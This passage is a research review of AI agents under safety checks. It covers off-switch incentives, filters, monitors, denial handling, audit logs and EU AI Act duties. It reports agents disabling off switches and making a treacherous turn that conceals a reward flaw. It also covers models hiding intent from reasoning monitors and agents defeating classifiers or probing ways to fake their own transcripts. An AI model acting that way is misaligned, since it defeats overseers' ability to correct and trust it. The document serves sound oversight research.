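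A related algorithm, Sarsa, values the next state by the next action rather than by the best one available. Langlois and Everitt describe two versions for agents with a check. Virtual Sarsa uses the action the policy would choose, and empirical Sarsa uses the action the check lets happen. In the example, virtual Sarsa values the path at 10 and leaves the stop alone, while empirical Sarsa values it at 5 and disables the stop. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, because it accounts for future interventions but not for the chance that the check will change its current action.

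### Tests with a supervisor, an off switch and whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small environment where the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. The agent can exploit a flaw in the reward function. Doing the task properly gives a reward of 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw gives 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent loses 3.

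They also used two tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, but many of its later moves are random.

The average rewards below follow from the rules of the first task, in which the agent has a 10% chance of being sent to the option it didn't choose.

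| Algorithm | What it learned under the supervisor | Average reward | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | To choose reality, where the supervisor catches it exploiting the flaw | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | To choose simulation and exploit the flaw there | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | To exploit the flaw in reality without the supervisor stopping it | 2.7 | Yes | No |

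An agent that always did the task properly would average 1.8. Evolution strategies beat that by learning what Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an agent cooperates until it would gain more by stopping. In the supervisor task, all 100 training runs of each algorithm ended with the same behavior.

Langlois and Everitt say that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable here, even though they earn the least reward. These agents' failed attempts reveal a flaw in the reward function to the supervisor, while the successful agent conceals it.

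But both algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignore anything that changes their actions, including damage they do to themselves. A designer can get the right behavior in both tasks by recording the action actually taken when a supervisor intervenes, and the intended action when the agent is drunk, but has to know in advance which changes the agent should ignore.

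### Safe interruptibility

This work builds on *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), in which Orseau and Armstrong looked for agents that would learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition, under which an agent is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions during training, it learns a policy that would eventually earn as much reward as possible if nobody interrupted it again.

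The agent needs enough uninterrupted experience to learn such a policy, so the supervisor can't interrupt it every time. The definition therefore includes a schedule in which the probability that an interruption takes effect starts below 1 and approaches 1 over time. This lets the agent explore early on and eventually gives the supervisor nearly complete control.

Orseau and Armstrong studied interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. They proved that Q-learning already meets the definition and that a modified version of Sarsa can too. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to any rule $P_A$, including one that depends on the agent's whole policy.

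Whether an algorithm learns off-policy or on-policy can't fully explain the difference between the algorithms, although *AI Safety Gridworlds* had explained it that way. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn from actions that another policy chose, while an on-policy algorithm learns from the actions of its own policy. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores the supervisor.

These results offer little reassurance about language-model agents. Developers usually train them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly toward higher reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists such methods among those that aren't safely interruptible, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this. In addition, the convergence proofs are for agents that keep a separate table entry for every action in every state, which would be impossible for a coding agent.

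The risk also extends beyond toy problems with an off switch. Langlois and Everitt point out that in the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, an agent learned to defeat the classifier that had replaced the human observer.

A drawback of safe interruptibility is that the agent learns nothing from interventions. If its reward doesn't count the harm, it will keep proposing the harmful action and will carry it out as soon as somebody removes the check.

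### Agents that depend on the filter

Hamilton and colleagues studied what happens when the check is removed. They trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft, using several kinds of filter and ten random starting points for each setup. They used an on-policy algorithm, PPO, and an off-policy one, SAC. After training, they tested every agent with the filter on and off. An agent depends on the filter if it can't behave safely and finish the task without it.

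In the docking task, a spacecraft must come within 20 meters of another at less than 0.2 meters per second, and the filter enforces a speed limit that falls as the two get closer. The table shows how often PPO agents docked when they had trained with a filter that switches to a backup controller. Some received a penalty during training whenever the filter intervened.

| Task | How the filter determines what is safe | Penalty? | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off |
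|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D docking | Safe set worked out in advance | No | 85% | 83% |
| 2D docking | Safe set worked out in advance | Yes | 88% | 89% |
| 2D docking | Simulates the backup controller | No | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking | Simulates the backup controller | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking | Simulates the backup controller | No | 50% | 44% |
| 3D docking | Simulates the backup controller | Yes | 89% | 92% |

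Dependence is clearest in the third row, where success fell from 92% to 34% without the filter. The agents in the first row had a much better success rate, but with the filter off they broke a safety constraint at about 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. Agents trained with the same filter and a penalty broke one about once per run.

Those agents seem to have learned from the penalty to avoid the speeds that trigger the filter. With the filter on, it intervened about 242 times per run for agents trained without the penalty and about once per run for agents trained with it. The penalty didn't always prevent dependence, though, as the fourth row shows.

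Chance also affects whether agents come to depend on the filter, since agents with the same setup but different random starting points could turn out either way. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a filter always carries some risk of dependence, and that a penalty makes it less likely. On the pendulum task, PPO agents trained with or without the penalty kept the pendulum upright in every test, whether or not the filter was on.

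Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the filter's action as though the agent had chosen it, hoping that the agent would learn from the correction. This went badly for PPO. The pendulum agents lasted all 200 steps with the filter on but only about 65 on average with it off. In the 2D docking task with the precomputed safe set, no agent trained this way ever docked. The researchers suspect that the constant corrections kept the agents from exploring alternatives. SAC agents trained this way did fine on the pendulum, with or without the filter.

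In the docking experiments, agents trained with SAC depended less on the safety check than agents trained with PPO, but they seldom learned to dock. In the 2D task with the precomputed safe set, SAC's success rate never exceeded 6%. The docking rewards had been chosen with PPO in mind, so these results are weak evidence for preferring either algorithm.

The most consistently effective method was to train without a filter and penalize the agent for breaking a constraint. This makes sense in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. If the agent has to train on a real machine, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalizing the agent when the filter corrects it.

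### Adding the shield during or after training

If the shield will stay on permanently, the designer has a different reason to include it in training: the agent can learn to work within its limits. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared shields that were active during training with shields added afterward in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*.

One task was cruise control, in which a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The agent trained without the shield had an average cost of 11,371 when the shield was added afterwards. The agent trained with the shield had an average cost of 6,912, which is 39.2% lower.

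An agent that trains without a shield can settle on a strategy that relies on unsafe actions. If a shield later replaces those actions, the resulting strategy may be poor. For example, a driver who plans to brake at the last moment will drive badly if a shield keeps braking earlier.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to repair the late-shielded agent by training the shield to pick the lowest-cost replacement when several actions were safe. This lowered the overall cost by only 5.3%, and the shield intervened 29.1% more often. Most of the loss therefore came from the agent's strategy rather than the shield's choice of replacement.

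Agents without a shield did best when the penalty for unsafe behavior was low, but they also broke the safety rule. Higher penalties made them safer but did not guarantee safety.

### Training through a filter

Later work on robots measures both the benefit of training with a filter and the dependence it can cause. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained agents to fly a simulated drone in a figure eight. They used a minimal-change filter to keep the drone within its limits, and subtracted a penalty that grew with the size of each correction:

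$$r_k^{\alpha} = r_k - \alpha \, \lVert u_{\text{proposed},k} - u_{\text{safe},k} \rVert^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much each correction costs the agent. The highest possible flight score was 250.

| How the agent trained | Score with filter | Score without filter | Training steps that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
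| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

With a light penalty, the agents flew well with the filter but could hardly fly without it. Raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 10 removed that difference on average and lowered the score with the filter by only about 3 points, although the unfiltered scores at $\alpha = 10$ varied a lot.

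A drone can score well without the filter and still fly unsafely. Every kind of agent broke limits once the filter was off, even at the highest penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore advise against removing it. The table supports a more modest use of the penalty, to keep the drone flyable if the filter fails.

On a real drone, agents trained with the filter scored up to 20% higher than agents trained with neither a filter nor a penalty for breaking limits. But agents trained with only the penalty came within 1.5% of the best result, so the filter's main advantage over the penalty was fewer violations during training.

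The robot controller from *FAITH* also trains through its filter, but its reward contains no safety penalty. When Zhang and colleagues trained the task policy without the filter and added it only afterward, the score in a simulated driving task fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98.44%. Each average covers only three training runs, and the lower score varied widely. In another test, they trained a new policy through a finished, frozen filter. That policy scored 18.46 and was safe in every run, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the policy adapting to the filter. Because the policy isn't rewarded for being safe on its own, a designer should expect it to need the filter permanently.

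*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger deterrent. Its agents control a machine and decide how long to wait before the next adjustment. An agent loses 100 points when the check overrides it, in a task where an ordinary step is worth a few. Agents trained with SAC ended up needing no overrides in any of the three main tasks. Those trained with PPO failed on the pendulum, either adjusting as often as possible or repeatedly triggering the check.

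Hamilton and colleagues found the reverse in docking, where PPO learned and SAC mostly didn't. In general, the choice of algorithm seems to matter less than how well it suits the task and the penalty. Haroon and colleagues suggest that algorithms that store and reuse past experience learn more easily from rare, large penalties.

A drop to zero overrides is good evidence that an agent has learned to act safely when the check predicts a machine's motion, because the agent avoids corrections by keeping that motion within safe limits. The drop is weaker evidence when the check is a language model that reads text, since the agent may have learned either to behave better or to hide bad behavior.

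### When a monitor's score becomes a training target

Penalizing a model for the bad intentions that a monitor finds in its written reasoning leaves most of the misbehavior in place and makes the model hide its intent, according to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which summarizes *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. OpenAI recommended against putting strong training pressure on that reasoning, in a passage that thezvi quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. In December 2025, the company published *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, a set of tests for how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning to understand its decisions. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues, warns that this ability may be fragile under different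 training methods.

The robot experiments support penalizing an agent whenever the check corrects it, while this result supports keeping the monitor's score out of training. A designer can do both by using different checks for each purpose. A check that measures a physical fact, or whether a protected branch still exists, can supply a training penalty with less risk because it doesn't rely on what the agent says about itself. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning is more useful if it stays out of training, because the agent then has no incentive to tailor its reasoning to the monitor.

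### What agents do after a denial

Deployed agents can also respond to a check without further training, because they read its verdict and choose what to do next. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex continued after a denial and found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases.

This is encouraging, but an agent that reaches an acceptable solution may have understood the objection, tried something else at random, or moved the work inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer and stops the run after repeated denials, partly to make them less likely.

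Verma and colleagues looked directly for harmful substitutes. In their tests of RAIL Guard, agents revised 31 plans after safety feedback, and none switched to a different unsafe call. That is a small sample. If the true rate of unsafe switches were $p$ and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing none in 31 would be $(1-p)^{31}$. This drops to 5% at:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/31} \approx 9\%$$

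The result therefore makes a rate above 9% unlikely, but it can't rule out one of 5%.

Agents still made unsafe calls with both the check and revision, and the check had presumably approved most of these calls initially. GPT-5.3, the least safe of the four models, made unsafe calls at a rate of 13.2% with the check alone and 14.0% with revision added. Cooperating after a denial doesn't prevent harmful calls that the check never denies.

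Neither result shows what would happen if developers trained agents on such runs. An agent that changes course within one session is using what it has just read, and the model stays the same. If developers later reward agents for finishing the task, even in runs where they got past an objection, they recreate the situation Langlois and Everitt describe.

### What each power rewards

A reward-maximizing agent's incentives depend on what powers the check has. Suppose a harmful shortcut yields a reward of 10, with no penalty for the harm, and the safe route yields 8. The check catches the shortcut with probability $d$.

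Under a veto that ends the task, trying the shortcut is worth $10(1-d)$, so the safe route is better once $d$ is above 20%. Under revision, a rejected agent can still take the safe route, minus a cost $c$ for the lost time. Trying the shortcut first is then worth:

$$10(1-d) + d\,(8 - c)$$

The safe route is better only if $d > 2/(2+c)$.

| What the check does when it catches the shortcut | Catch rate needed to deter the agent |
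|---|---|
| Ends the task | Above 20% |
| Logs a score that doesn't affect the reward | No rate is high enough |
| Subtracts 5 from the reward but lets the action run | Above 40% |
| Asks for a revision that costs 0.1 | Above 95% |
| Asks for a revision that costs 1 | Above 67% |

When an agent can easily revise a rejected plan, it has little reason not to try the harmful plan first. Designers can make each rejection count against the agent, either with a penalty in training or with a limit on denials, as in Codex.

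But a veto also gives the agent more to gain from disabling the check. In the earlier example, the stop halved the value of a path worth 10, so giving up 1 to disable it was worthwhile. If each stop instead took away 0.5 and let the agent try again, with the same chance of another stop, the agent would face one stop on average and earn 9.5. That is more than the 9 it would get by disabling the stop, so it would do better to leave the stop alone. A harsher check deters harmful proposals more strongly but gives the agent more reason to disable it, so it is more important that the agent can't reach the check's settings or off switch.

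A logged score creates neither incentive as long as nobody uses it to decide which behavior to reward. If developers discard the flagged runs and train on the rest, the score becomes a training target.

These calculations apply to agents that learn to maximize reward under the check. An agent that is trying to carry out the request but has misread it mainly needs an explanation of what went wrong. The same explanation can also help an agent that is pursuing a goal of its own.

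A designer can't give reasons only to honest agents, but can choose what the reasons reveal. If a check denies an action with the message "Ask the user before changing the shared server", an honest agent has everything it needs to continue, while a dishonest one learns less about how to get past the check than it would from an account of which words or steps led to the denial.

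## What human overseers can audit

Suppose the shared branches are gone the next morning. The people responsible need to know whether the agent proposed the deletion, how the safety check judged it, and who let it run. They can learn this only from the log, and how much power the check has affects what the log contains.

A log of executed actions can be accurate and still mislead. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both steps but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a check blocked it, and that a person approved the reworded version. An auditor can't tell an ordinary email from one that the agent reworded to get past the check.

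### What each design records and hides

A veto based on a fixed rule leaves the most dependable record. If the log contains the command, the version of the rule and any facts the rule depends on, an auditor can reapply the rule and get the same verdict. For GitHub's deletion rule, those facts would include who had permission to bypass it at the time. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) presents a check that records the inputs, the decision and a reason code for every operation it accepts or rejects, so that a separately written program can reconstruct the decisions.

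An auditor may not be able to reproduce a model-based veto's decision, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same input and the developer may have replaced the model since the incident. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. An auditor who still has the model and its exact input could rerun the check 100 times on a command it had allowed and find that it blocks the command 70 times. That would show the case was close, but not why the check allowed the command during the incident.

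Many approvals also come without reasons. The fast first stage of Claude Code's check answers only yes or no, according to Anthropic, so most approved actions have no written explanation. When something goes wrong, an auditor needs to know why the check approved the action.

Substitution can make an agent look safer than it is. A preemptive shield offers the agent only safe actions, so there is no record of what the agent would otherwise have proposed. If the water tank holds 94 liters and the shield doesn't allow the closed valve to be opened, the log shows only that the valve stayed closed, whether or not the agent would have opened it. Some agents rate all the possible actions before choosing one, so the designer can record the top-rated action before the shield removes the unsafe ones.

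A post-posed shield receives the agent's proposed action and can replace it, but the designer has to log both the proposal and the replacement for overseers to see what changed. In the docking experiments by Hamilton and colleagues, an overseer who saw only the executed maneuvers could easily have missed which agents the filter was constantly correcting.

A risk score covers the actions that run as well as those that don't, so reviewers can later recalibrate it against outcomes. If 1,000 actions that ran each scored 10% and reviewers find that 20 of them did harm, a score of 10% meant a risk of about 2%. A veto removes part of this evidence, because nobody observes what a blocked action would have done.

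Confidence scores can also help auditors choose what to read. RAIL Guard, the tool that Verma and colleagues tested, attaches a confidence estimate to its evaluations. Of the quarter of written answers with the lowest confidence, 26.2% failed the tool's standard, compared with 0.56% of the quarter with the highest. An auditor who read only the lowest quarter would find about two-thirds of the failures. But RAIL Guard also decided which answers failed, so these figures don't show that low confidence predicts real harm.

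Revision can hide how an agent arrived at an acceptable final action. TRIAD keeps rejected proposals out of the agent's permanent history, so an auditor who relied on that history would never see them. If an agent first proposed deleting the shared branches and switched to the local ones after an objection, the rejected proposal is the best evidence of what it would do without a check. RAIL Guard keeps a history of each round of repair for this reason.

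When a safety check escalates a command to a person, a recorded approval shows only that someone clicked. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Codex users can also approve a type of action for a whole session, so a command may be logged as approved by someone who never saw it. Recording how long the person took would help a little, because an approval half a second after a long command appeared almost certainly means that nobody read it. A long pause doesn't prove that somebody did.

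*Brain API* (2026) measures how much a fuller record adds, using six questions that an auditor might ask afterwards, including why the system rejected each alternative and whether someone else can check the decision. A log with one proposal and one verdict contained the answers to two of the questions, while a record that included the rejected alternatives contained all six. The researchers chose the questions, and their own system produces the fuller record. They compared what the records contained and did not test how well people understood them.

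### An audit of 10,000 actions

OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of Codex with Auto-review shows what an auditor can and can't learn from a check's decisions.

| What happened to the action | Number | What the auditor can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 | Harm the reviewer had no chance to stop |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 | Misses |
| Denied, and Codex continued by a safer path | 4 | Wrong blocks, and whether the new path was really safer |
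| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 | Wrong blocks, and whether the user then overrode the denial |

The auditor can read all 7 denials and judge how many were wrong. But the denials contain no information about misses, because every miss is an action that the check approved.

To look for misses, the auditor needs a random sample of the 713 approved actions. Suppose the auditor examines 300 and finds no harmful ones. As with RAIL Guard's 31 revised plans, the 95% upper bound on the harmful share $p$ is the value at which a clean sample of $n$ actions would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

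$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n = 300$, the bound is 1%, or about 7 of the 713 approved actions. The rule gives a slightly high bound here because the sample covers a large part of the group. An exact calculation gives 5 actions.

The check denied only 7 actions, so even a few misses would give it a high false negative rate. If all 7 denials were correct and the check also missed 7 harmful actions, the rate would be 50%. With 5 misses it would be 42%. A clean sample of 300 therefore can't rule out that the check misses nearly half of the harmful actions it reviews. To rule out even two misses, the auditor would have to examine 554 of the 713 and find no harmful actions.

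The actions inside the sandbox need their own sample. A clean sample of 300 would again give a bound of 1%, but 1% of 9,280 is about 93 actions. By the same rule, lowering the bound to 7 actions would take a clean sample of almost 4,000. A harmful action inside the sandbox will usually do less damage than one outside it, so a designer may reasonably accept the looser bound.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every harmful action in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only a share $h$ of them, the bound becomes roughly $3/(hn)$. With $h = 0.5$, the clean sample of 300 would allow for about 14 misses among the approved actions instead of 7.

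### How well people read a full record

No published experiment appears to compare how accurately auditors judge the same agent when its safety check works by veto, score, revision loop or escalation. Some related studies tested how well people find faults when they have a detailed record, and the results are discouraging.

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) had an expert carry out AI safety experiments, some honestly and some with deliberate flaws that changed the conclusion. For each project, human auditors received the code, the report and a log of file changes and terminal commands. They had 90 minutes of working time and help from AI, and they could run their own experiments.

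In random pairs of audits, one of a sabotaged project and one of an honest project, human auditors were more suspicious of the sabotaged project 59% of the time. This was not statistically significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing. They fully identified a given flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have found it. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 73% and 32% on the same two measures, although it couldn't run experiments. Combining the correct findings of two human audits raised the average identification score from 21.9% to 33.9%, so a second auditor is useful if somebody can tell which findings are right.

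Subtle flaws in research are much harder to spot than a deleted branch, so these figures don't belong in the calculation above. But they suggest that a complete log may not be enough for overseers to catch harm that looks like ordinary work.

A better layout of an agent's record may not make overseers much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of 12 people each with an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people found the agent's step-by-step record long and tiring, and 10 of 12 attempts at a task about the price of aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were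 more confident that the agent was right.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. This could be a particular problem for revision, though nobody seems to have tested it. When a log shows that the check flagged a problem and the agent corrected itself, the agent looks careful, and an auditor might trust its final action for that reason.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar gap between activity and oversight among 36 people who supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, even though they found far more defects on some than on others.

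In ordinary work, many people don't monitor agents closely. Salerno and colleagues report that 40.2% of the practitioners they surveyed let agents run with little active monitoring, and several interviewees skipped the reasoning that agents displayed.

A second AI can read far more of an agent's log than a person can, but people may then defer to it. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tested AI systems with and without help from AI. The help led them to find more successful attacks, but they often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change.

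### What a useful log contains

An auditor who wants to reconstruct a decision needs at least these fields:

- The exact action that the agent proposed, and the action that ran if it was different.
- The verdict, with the score if there was one.
- The reason for the verdict.
- The version of the check, including its model, its instructions and its rules. Companies and users can edit Auto-review's policy, so the same command may pass on one computer and fail on another.
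- What the check saw. Claude Code's check doesn't read tool outputs, for example, so an auditor who does read them may blame it for ignoring evidence it never had.
- Every rejected draft, linked to the proposal that replaced it.
- Who overrode the check, and whether their approval covered one action or a whole session.
- The result of the action. The decision log in *Faramesh* (2026) leaves this out by design, so an auditor would need to match it with a separate record of what ran.

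Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check against the log, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". Each check returns "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". They prove that if a rule depends on a field that is missing from every relevant entry, the result is always "undecidable". For example, if no entry has an approval field, overseers can't tell from the log whether anyone approved a deletion, however many entries it contains.

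Designers can save space by recording routine actions in less detail. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) does this for agents that manage wireless networks. Actions that pass quickly get a minimal record, while riskier ones get a full record with the versions of the model, the policy and the check. Each rejection produces a receipt with the attempt number, the reason and the conditions that the action violated. But any unsafe action that the check misses will be among the approved ones, so even the minimal record has to contain enough to investigate it.

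It is less clear whether the log should include the agent's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends recording it, along with rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information, while the record in *Runtime Authorization* leaves out private reasoning. Reasoning can show why an agent wanted to delete a branch, but it becomes less informative if developers later use it as a training target and the agent learns to conceal its intentions. The log may also hold passwords and personal data, so somebody has to decide who can read it.

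The log also has to be hard to alter. Agents in the Hugging Face incident looked into faking and deleting their own transcripts, so an agent shouldn't be able to write to the log that auditors rely on. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026), only the component that makes the decisions can write to the log, and it can add entries but not remove them.

A hash chain provides stronger protection. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some data, and each entry's fingerprint $h_i$ depends on the event $e_i$ and on the previous fingerprint:

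$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the later ones. A person who controls the whole log could recompute the chain from that point on, so the strongest designs also sign the entries with a secret key kept elsewhere. Neither measure reveals events that the software never recorded.

Such a log needn't slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, which checks each tool call and writes a signed, chained record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Reconstructing a missing log is much harder. They also describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's text so that auditors can later work out which agent wrote what. With all identifying labels removed, the method named the right agent only 22% to 24% of the time.

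### What companies record for coding agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both let companies export logs of what their coding agents do. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) lists the events Codex can export, including the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool call results, and network requests that its rules allowed or denied. Ordinary security software can report that a file changed or a program started. The Codex log also shows what the user asked for, which helps investigators distinguish a mistake from expected behavior.

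When security software at OpenAI flags something unusual that Codex did, an AI agent reads the Codex log and gives its analysis to the security team. This makes it practical to investigate many alerts. It also creates the risk, identified in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, that people will accept the AI's account without checking it.

According to OpenAI, Auto-review's transcripts stay on the user's computer by default, and the user can have Codex analyze them before changing the policy. They could supply the sample of approved actions needed for the audit above. A company that wants to audit many users would have to collect their transcripts in one place.

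Anthropic's *Monitoring* page explains how a company can turn on similar exports for Claude Code. For Cowork, its agent for office work, Anthropic documents an event that records each permission decision, including the tool's name, whether the decision was to accept or reject, and its source, such as a configuration setting, a script, or a user's temporary or permanent approval. An auditor can therefore tell whether a user had just approved the action or a standing permission allowed it. But the event has no separate field for the reason, so the auditor would need other records to learn why somebody allowed the action.

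### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require logging and human oversight only for systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can qualify. It can be a product that needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, or a safety component of such a product. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the areas in that list include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

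An agent that tidies branches normally falls outside both groups, while one that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk. General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under the draft guidelines, which aren't binding, a system counts as high-risk if its maker presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses.

The draft guidelines for the EU AI Act treat several AI systems as one when each system's output influences a decision, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). On that reading, a planning agent and its model-based check would probably count as a single system, and any duties that apply to the agent would also apply to the check.

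As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for product safety. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance. For other systems, it doesn't specify whether logs must include rejected proposals. A blocked attempt to delete a hospital's records is arguably an event that reveals a risk, so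 a company that logged only executed actions might not comply.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A stop button alone might not satisfy this for an agent halfway through a database migration. The article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system, but it doesn't require evidence that they catch errors.

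The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These companies must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Providers have the same log-keeping duty under *Article 19*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Six months is enough to investigate a deleted branch, because colleagues will notice the loss within days, but a slow leak of customer data could take longer to discover.
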